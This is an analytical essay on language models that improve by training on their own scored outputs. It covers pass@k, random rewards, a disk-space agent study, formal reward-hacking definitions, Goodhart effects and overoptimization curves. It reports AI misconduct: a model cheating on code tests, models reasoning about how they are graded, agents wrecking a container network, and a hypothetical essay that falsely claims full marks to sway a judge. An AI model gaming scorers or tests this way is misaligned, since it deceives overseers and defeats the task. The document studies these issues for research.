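$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The gain probably comes partly from sampling the traces at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model's most likely words even more likely. Training on these samples pushes the model towards its own most common choices. If those choices include the correct syntax, the model will make fewer syntax errors.

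### Longer plans on familiar tasks

Corrêa and colleagues asked whether the model had learned to plan or had only picked up simple tricks such as formatting its answers properly. Their evidence for planning is that later generations found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the base model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the longer plans probably came from tasks that earlier generations had failed, not from wasted steps.

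This is decent evidence of skill, but the experiment measured progress on the same 1,000 tasks that supplied the training traces. The researchers did this deliberately, to see how far a model could get with only its own solutions. The filter kept at most one trace per task, so the 356 traces came from 356 different Blocksworld tasks that earlier generations had solved. All 154 tasks that the fifth generation solved could be among those, so the model may have recalled some of the longer plans.

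Recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model that had memorized its training data would have solved about 356 tasks, more than twice as many as this one did. Some generation also had to be the first to find each long plan, with no stored solution to that task. That first success may have been luck, since every generation brought another thousand attempts, and later generations could then train on it. Testing the model on new tasks from the same generating program would separate skill from recall much better than plan length does.

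### New ability or more frequent ability

If the fifth generation did do better on fresh tasks, it would have learned by the definition used here. But it may have learned to do things the base model couldn't, or only to do more reliably what the base model could already do occasionally.

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

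$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, they draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ include at least one correct answer:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure detects abilities that the model shows only rarely. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 80% of attempts and the second in none. Pass@1 would rise from 16% to 40%, but pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50% because the model could no longer solve the second problem.

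Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic check of each answer, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

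With enough tries, a model may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is a much smaller concern for programming problems because a program has to pass all its tests. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that analysis covered only two competition problems.

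They conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. A simple argument supports this conclusion. If the model never solves a given problem, the filter keeps no traces for that problem. If it solves the problem with probability $p$, training on valid traces for that problem can at most multiply the probability of each by $1/p$, so a trace with zero probability stays at zero.

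Training also builds into the model some of the selection that an external scorer did. The base model's high pass@256 helps a user only if something can pick the correct answer out of 256 samples, but a user benefits from the trained model's higher pass@1 without a scorer.

Their comparison with distillation, which trains a model on the traces of a stronger one, fits this argument. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every $k$ they tested. The stronger model's traces can contain solutions that the base model would almost never have written itself.

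### Replies to Yue and colleagues

The argument about zero probabilities treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on problems it can sometimes solve may therefore help with problems it has never solved. Corrêa and colleagues hope for this effect, describing simple plans as building blocks for longer ones.

A model may gain a new ability without learning any new step. Suppose a plan needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million tries, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is roughly 0.02%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the whole plan succeeds 12% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes the 20-step plan is new. Whether training added an ability or made existing ones more reliable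 depends on whether one counts whole solutions or steps.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) poses this choice in its title and cites two replies from 2025. In one, Yuan and colleagues argue that language models learn new skills by composing old ones. In the other, Xumeng Wen and colleagues argue that training with checked answers does encourage correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues. It claims that a model can go beyond what its base model can do if it is trained with a curriculum, which typically moves from easier problems to harder ones.

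The planning experiment allows a rough check. In Blocksworld, the base model had 156 successes over three runs and solved 5 tasks every time. The remaining 141 successes cover at most 141 tasks, so it solved at most 146 tasks at least once. The fifth generation had 462 successes and solved 38 tasks every time. It solved each other task at most twice, so the remaining 348 successes cover at least 174 tasks, and it solved at least 212 tasks at least once. Pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, therefore rose from at most 14.6% to at least 21.2%. The same arithmetic gives a rise from at most 12.1% to at least 25.6% in Rovers and from at most 8.0% to at least 11.5% in Sokoban.

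So the filtered training did more than help the system succeed more often at the same few tasks in three tries. But three tries are far fewer than the tens or hundreds at which the curves of Yue and colleagues cross, and the results were still for the training tasks.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in a model's text the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They used a base version of Qwen3 4B that solved 10.0% of 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in a single try. Reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token (a word or part of one) wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's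 usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

Each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long, so these results don't show that training added very little. The gain also didn't come from making the base model's likeliest solutions more frequent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sampling method that favors those solutions. It helped by 2 to 4 points on an easier benchmark and gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems.

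This shows that the answer checks supplied information that the base model's own preferences lacked. It doesn't refute the claim by Yue and colleagues that the base model can already write the correct solutions, since a correct solution may be an unlikely one. On the AIME problems, the trained model was still ahead with 16 tries, at 40% against 30%. But its solutions were less varied, and with 256 tries it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%.

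For the models tested so far, the evidence suggests that most of the gain comes from making existing abilities more reliable. But these studies used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the scorer may not need much information about which answers are correct. In an extreme case, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

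The result is odd because a reward unrelated to the output should not, on average, change the model. With such a reward, the expected REINFORCE update is the average reward multiplied by the expected gradient of the output's log-probability, which is zero, as in the unfiltered case. Any steady gain must come from some other feature of the training. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

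One explanation is clipping, a rule in many training algorithms that limits how much an update can change an output's probability. Clipping can favor outputs that were already common, and Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which suits these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and makes little use of the rewards.

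Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before the experiment. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, much of the 21.4-point rise came from recalling answers already in the model's weights.

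The third explanation is that the gains come from the general strength of the model. Its supporters argue that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family. But Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, but warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

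*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes it less likely that contamination is the whole explanation. The experimenters trained a version of OLMo-2 on random tokens in place of math problems, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompts still included an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The 68.5% is a maximum, so typical runs probably ended lower.

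Their explanation is that the instruction draws out useful behavior and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. The model's weights changed, and it solved more held-out problems without any selection among its answers. By the definition used here, it learned, even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were right.

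## What "without explicit instruction" leaves in place

People who say that a system improved "without explicit instruction" may mean that nobody stated a goal, that nobody stated a method, or that the system received no feedback. The improvement is fully uninstructed only if all three are true. The model that improved at mathematics when its rewards were decided by coin toss, for example, still had an instruction in its prompt.

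### Goal, method and feedback

In the essay loop, the prompt states the goal but not how to reach it, and the scorer supplies the feedback. Autoresearch and the planning experiment follow much the same pattern.

"Without human supervision" is an even looser phrase. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists substitutes for a person's answer or preference on each task: statistics from the model itself, stored references, and observable outcomes in an environment. All of these are still feedback. The survey also notes that a program can compute the rewards once people have supplied the answers. So a loop that runs by itself may still depend on a human judgment for every task.

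A prompt can also omit a method that the model already learned in training. A language model doesn't need instructions for clearing a computer's cache, because the text it trained on very likely contains the commands many times.

All three would be missing only if a model wrote from an empty prompt and trained on everything it wrote, with no grades or selection. The unfiltered run by Corrêa and colleagues came closest, but each of its prompts still described a planning task to solve.

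### The information in a choice

Selection gives the system information even if the scorer never explains its choices. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a loop keeps one of $n$ candidates, and candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the one it keeps, the choice conveys at most

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i \;\le\; \log_2 n$$

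Keeping one of eight candidates conveys at most 3 bits, so 30 cycles convey at most 90 bits. The figure is lower when the winner is easy to predict. If one of the eight wins 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally, each choice conveys about 0.75 bits.

At the usual eight bits per character, 90 bits can store only eleven characters, enough for "be specific". Nearly everything in the final essay comes from the generator. But 90 bits can also pick out one sequence of choices from $8^{30}$, or about $10^{27}$, so a scorer can strongly influence an essay without supplying any of its words.

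The same calculation applies to a filter that passes or rejects each output. At the base model's 5.2% pass rate in Blocksworld, a thousand of these decisions contain at most about 295 bits of information.

These limits apply only to the scorer's choice. If the loop also shows the generator a whole-number grade from 0 to 100, each grade can add up to 6.7 bits. A 200-character error message can carry up to 1,600 bits. A scorer that picks at random still passes on 3 bits per cycle, but those bits contain no information about quality.

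### Shaped by a scorer, or aiming at it

A scorer can change a system's behavior even if the system has no notion of the scorer. *LIFT* (2026) includes a training run in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, got full marks for any answer that met every formal constraint in the prompt, whether or not it addressed the question. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 training steps. One answer that got full marks, to what looks like a mathematics question, began as a string of numbers wrapped in quotation marks.

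Nobody instructed the model to write less. Short answers probably offered fewer chances to break a constraint, so training made them more common. This could happen even if the model had no information that a checker existed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known video game case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

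Turner (2022) argues more generally, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin, training strengthens computations that are mostly about trash and bins. The robot may later work out that a button delivers the rewards, but it hasn't been rewarded for thinking about the button.

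One reply is that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

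Turner's essay covers methods such as REINFORCE, and therefore filtered fine-tuning, but it has limits, some of which he states himself. He allows that reward can become an agent's target and says he had not analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may start with thoughts about them that further training can strengthen.

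Critics think the title of Turner's essay claims too much. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum post asking for proofs or experiments on the question, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is most plausible for programs that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, later wrote that reward-seeking behavior is compatible with its main point and quite likely to occur. His example was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests used to check its code.

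*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to examine when training would favor thinking about the grader. In a simplified version, suppose 1% of a model's attempts start by working out what the grader rewards, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50%. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of attempts that succeeded, the odds of grader-focused reasoning grow 1.2-fold each round. After 30 rounds, it appears in about 70% of attempts. The growth stops if practice raises the success rate of the other attempts to 60% as well.

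The full model, which covers many training tasks at once, predicts that more varied tasks make grader-focused reasoning more likely, provided such reasoning helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. That condition is plausible for an AI model trained on thousands of different tasks, but the post's author says the assumptions may be unrealistic and has not tested them on real AI models. A commenter pointed out that the post blurs two distinctions, whether an agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. A system could make elaborate plans for freeing disk space without ever considering the program that measures the space.

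Some real models reason about grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that such reasoning increased during some of the training meant to improve the abilities of o3 and newer OpenAI models. The increase appeared in games as well as in evaluations. This makes it more plausible that these models aim at the scorer, but what a model writes about graders is hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning contained so many layers of guesses about what "they" wanted that it could be read almost any way.

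Better evidence would come from separating the score from the task and seeing which one the behavior follows. For the game agent, this means moving the coin. For a language model, Højmark and colleagues instill contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If the model's behavior changes with the belief while the task stays the same, the model is responding to what it believes the grader rewards. Turner's definition suggests a more direct test, in which the model chooses between a higher score with the task undone and a finished task with no score. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) notes that when training ends, the process that shapes an agent's dispositions stops, but the agent continues to pursue its targets. The choice test is therefore easier to interpret on a frozen model.

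### Training a model to free disk space

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) claim that their models developed new learning strategies without explicit instruction. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, on its own successful attempts to free disk space. The model worked in a simulated network of containers, which are isolated computing environments with their own files, permissions and passwords. It started with access to one container and had to work out how to reach the others.

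In each run, the model first wrote code to explore its surroundings, then listed strategies for gaining space, and finally wrote code to carry out a strategy. If its code failed, the model saw the error message and had up to three chances to fix the code. If the run ended with a net gain in space, every prompt and response in it became a row of training data.

After collecting 4,500 rows, the researchers added 500 from an older collection of questions and answers, to limit forgetting, and trained the next version. As in the planning experiment, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

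The model was given a goal and plenty of feedback, but not a method. The system prompt told it to discover and free up space for future backups. The other prompts told it to explore first and then list strategies, but left the choice of method open. The change in free space determined which runs were kept, and later prompts included what the model had learned in recent runs. Dodgson and colleagues write that the environment provides no "semantic feedback", but the error messages surely count, since they describe what went wrong. They also deny that the space gained is a reward, but fine-tuning only on runs that gained space has the effect of a 0/1 reward.

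The researchers trained three separate lines of models, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, through 13 versions. All three followed the same procedure for the first five versions. After that, Terese trained on all earlier data, Miri on data from the three most recent versions, and Katalin on data from three high-performing earlier versions. To evaluate each version, the researchers ran it three times for 100 runs in newly generated environments and kept the results out of the training data.

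| Average share of space freed | Terese | Miri | Katalin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (untrained) | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Version 2 | 10.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Version 5 | 12.8% | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| Version 10 | 17.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Version 13 | 16.6% | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The gains in new environments show that Terese and Miri learned, under the definition used here. The skill also carried over to a Windows-based system, where the original model freed 3.6% of the space, Terese's last version freed 15.7%, Miri's 8.2% and Katalin's 4.8%.

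The skill was narrow, and the models had not become better programmers in general. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original model solved 77.6% on the first try, and the three final versions solved between 74.1% and 75.6%. Dodgson and colleagues concluded that the gains did not come at the expense of general coding, which is fair for a loss of two to four points.

More than half of Terese's gain came from the first round of training. In the runs that supplied the training data, the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 20.9% to 76.7% between versions 1 and 2. For Miri, neither that share nor the space freed changed much in that round. Much of the early gain may therefore have come from learning to write code that ran in this particular setup, similar to the planning model's progress with syntax.

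Dodgson and colleagues treat Miri as their breakthrough and as evidence for "indefinite, human-free improvement" with limited data. In the separate evaluations, Miri freed 8.7% of the space at version 8 and 9.0% at version 13, which looks more like a plateau. Miri and Terese also differed by a factor of almost four at version 2, when their training procedures were still identical. With only one line per procedure, much of the later difference may be due to chance.

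Katalin's decline is even harder to interpret because the paper describes its selection rule in three ways. In one passage, the researchers choose the three earlier versions with the highest share of working code. A heading refers to the three datasets with the most space freed, and a formula selects the three individual runs that gained the most. Version 13 trained on datasets 8, 10 and 11, which fit none of these rules.

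Dodgson and colleagues attribute the decline to an emphasis on peak performance, and they take the poor results of versions 12 and 13 as a sign of genuine divergence rather than a one-off dip. But both versions started from the same original model and trained on the same three datasets, so version 13 was close to a repeat of version 12. Its similar result (5.7% against 5.8%) shows that these datasets reliably produced a weak model, but not that Katalin was still getting worse.

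### The failed first tries

Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to write failing code on purpose, because the error messages were informative and debugging gave them extra chances to explore. They call this meta-learning. Over 13 versions, the share of Terese's code that ran rose from 20.9% to 85.5% in the runs that supplied the training data. Its first-try success rose from 11.0% to 54.9% by version 3, then fell to zero at version 6 and stayed there. Katalin's first-try success also stayed at zero from version 6.

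The two figures seem to conflict. The paper describes a run without errors as containing two pieces of code, one for exploring and one for gaining space. A run with one failed try contains three, of which at most two work. If no run succeeded on the first try, no more than 67% of all attempts could have worked. The 85.5% figure makes sense only if it counts code that worked after debugging, or if runs contained more code than the paper describes. In the first case, the models became much better at ending up with working code but stopped getting it right on the first try.

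The pattern is also less steady than those figures suggest. In the separate evaluations, Terese's first-try success was 30.7% at version 9 and 35.3% at version 11 before returning to zero at version 13. Miri's rose and fell throughout. This variation gives no particular support to the idea that a model had discovered the value of failing on purpose, though such a model might vary this way.

Dodgson and colleagues don't consider a more mechanical explanation. A successful run without errors produced three rows of training data, and every correction added another. A run that needed all three corrections for both pieces of code produced nine rows, six of them containing code that failed. The training gave every row equal credit. A dataset of 4,500 rows could therefore hold 1,500 runs without errors or only 500 runs that needed every correction, in which case 3,000 rows would contain failed code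 labelled as good.

On this explanation, the models copied failures because the training data presented failures as successes. No version had to work out that error messages were useful. The researchers chose to give equal credit partly so that the models would learn to debug in several steps, which makes it difficult to call the resulting reliance on debugging uninstructed.

The mechanical explanation also has a gap. A run has only one first try at each piece of code, however many corrections it contains, so the extra rows don't directly increase the proportion of failures among first tries. They would have to act indirectly, through the weights that the model uses for every prompt. For instance, a habit learned from failed corrections could spread to first tries. Clean runs may also end in a gain more often, which would work against the decline. A rate of exactly zero over a whole data-gathering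 run suggests some fixed quirk, such as a line of code that always triggers an error in this setup.

Training with equal weight per run would test whether the extra rows caused the failures. Each row from a three-row run would get a weight of 1/3, and each row from a nine-row run 1/9. If first-try success recovered and the models still freed as much space, the failures were probably a side effect of how training counted rows. If first-try success stayed at zero, the extra rows were not the cause.

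That result still wouldn't show that the failures were deliberate, since even a low-weight run presents its failed code as a good example. The researchers could also blank out the error messages. If the models fail in order to learn from those messages, this should remove the benefit of failing, and further training with blank messages should make first-try failures rarer.

### When the resource is the score

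Dodgson and colleagues also claim that their design makes "proxy optimisation impossible" and reward hacking unstable. They argue that the agent needs disk space to survive, so disk space is not a proxy for success. Space can hold copies of the agent and its training data, so a strategy that exploits the measurement without gaining real space would use up the resource its future depends on.

The design does block one common kind of hack. Code that looks convincing but does nothing might well pass a language model judge, but it frees no space, so it never enters the training data. The increases in Terese and Miri are increases in measured space, which a judge's approval could not establish.

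But in the experiment, survival did not depend on disk space. The researchers stored the weights and the training data, and they continued every line no matter how much space it freed. Katalin's version 12 freed about half as much as version 11, and the researchers trained version 13 anyway. The program that selected runs for the training data was an ordinary scorer. It kept any run with a net gain in free space, however small.

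Whether a model can hack such a scorer depends on what the scorer's designers want. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal for the same kind of system, states that "a solution that results in more space being gained is always correct". If the designers want only free space, score and quality are the same, and reward hacking is impossible by definition. But the purpose stated in the prompt was to make room for future backups, and a model that gained space by deleting the files someone meant to back up would defeat that purpose.

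Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) warn in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* that optimizing a stand-in for what people want can overlook side effects. The disk-space experiment had serious side effects: the agents sometimes damaged the container network so badly that it became unusable. The experimenters then generated a new network, so the damage did not affect the agents' later runs. They chose the task partly to observe how long a commercial model would take to unlearn its refusal to write potentially destructive code.

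A simpler weakness is that the measurement records only the net change during a run, so it doesn't distinguish space freed from old files from space freed by clearing up junk that an earlier run left behind. The earlier run would show a loss, but the filter discards losing runs without penalizing them. The paper doesn't report that this happened, but under its scheme a model could earn credit for clearing up its own junk without any lasting gain in space.

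Both papers suggest money as an alternative resource, and the earlier one also suggests social media followers. Each would bring its own version of the problem, because a trading account can grow through fraud and followers can be bought.

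## How score and quality come apart when a model is trained on the score

When a model trains on outputs that an imperfect scorer selected, the model's score can rise while the quality of its outputs stays flat or falls. Several experiments have tracked score and quality in the same run.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the preprint of their paper on reward gaming, gave the first formal definition. It compares policies, which are ways of behaving. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average score that policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ its average quality. The scorer is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

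$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A scorer is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and lowers quality. If no such pair exists, raising the score can never lower quality, and the scorer is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A scorer that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising the score never leaves the owner worse off. The robot must clean at least one more counted room to raise its score, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen. A scorer that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to a clean attic alone than to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

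The first scorer is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on the score and 0.5 for the owner. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 on the score and 1 for the owner, so the worse policy gets the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that in general, over all randomized policies, a scorer is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as quality does, or if the score or the quality is the same for every policy.

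Because language models choose their words at random, nearly every imperfect scorer for them is hackable in this sense. A scorer counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that such a conservative definition weakens their conclusion, and they leave open when a hackable scorer is safe enough under limited optimization.

Everyday usage of "reward hacking" is looser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, either because the score is flawed or because a gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. The sense used here also covers a score that rises while quality stays flat, which would not satisfy the second inequality.

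### The four Goodhart effects

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them. The essay loop can produce all four, especially if the drafting model also trains on the winning essays.

The regressional effect is the winner's curse, in which selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raised those scores. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind of effect to correct, since one can discount the scores in advance. When a model is trained on many selected essays, random scoring errors tend to average out, but if the scorer always overrates a confident tone, the model can learn to write confidently.

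The extremal effect appears when optimization moves outputs outside the range where score and quality were correlated. Suppose longer essays are better between 300 and 800 words, and the judge has learned to give longer essays higher scores. If training then pushes the essays to 3,000 words, their scores keep rising even though the extra words are padding.

In the causal effect, score and quality share a cause, but changing one doesn't change the other. Students who research school uniforms well tend to argue well and cite statistics, so a judge may learn to reward statistics. A model that adds figures without doing any research then scores higher without arguing any better. Unlike with the padding, the score stops tracking quality even at an ordinary number of statistics. A researcher could detect this by adding figures to finished essays and asking a careful reader to grade both versions.

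In the adversarial effect, an agent games the scorer. For example, the drafting model might end its essay by claiming that a panel of teachers has already given the essay full marks. An agent with its own aims could do this deliberately, but training could also reinforce such a claim if it first appeared by chance.

The damage from these effects depends on how large the scorer's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the score too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. With the bell-curve errors assumed earlier for the winner's curse, quality keeps rising. If the judge instead occasionally gives a bad essay an enormous mark, the highest scores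 come mainly from such mistakes, and a longer search finds more of them.

### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

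They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. For both, they measured how far the resulting behavior had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

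This is zero if the two behave identically and grows as the optimized policy favors outputs that the starting model rarely wrote.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. If no answers tie,

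$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

$R$ starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so their values differ between the two formulas.

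The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. That gives

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

At twice that distance, the true reward returns to its starting value. If, for illustration, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 148 candidates to reach.

| Candidates ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
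| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The quality curve is so flat near its peak that a hundred candidates and a thousand give almost the same result, and someone checking only that range could conclude that overoptimization is harmless. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000.

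The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the true reward is $b\,d^*$. The formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning moves much farther in KL distance than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so KL distance can't be used to compare the two methods.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common precaution, worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

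They also connect the curves to the four Goodhart effects. If normally distributed error were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the proxy score. But true reward fell, which they attribute mostly to the extremal effect, because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They think their models were too weak to produce the adversarial effect and caution that the curves might not hold for models that can.

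### What later work confirmed and revised

*Direct alignment* methods train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, did about as well. The rise and fall in quality therefore looks more secure than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

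Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward can never exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among the possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller term, the ceiling is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the early rise Gao and colleagues saw. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so the ceiling nearly reproduces the $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ ceiling on the best of $n$ draws.

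When the data term is smaller, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a tenth. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The bound explains why quality rises and why the rise is limited, but it doesn't predict how steeply quality falls afterwards. As in the earlier experiment, the gold reward model's scores may not match what people want.

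### Learning to convince the judge

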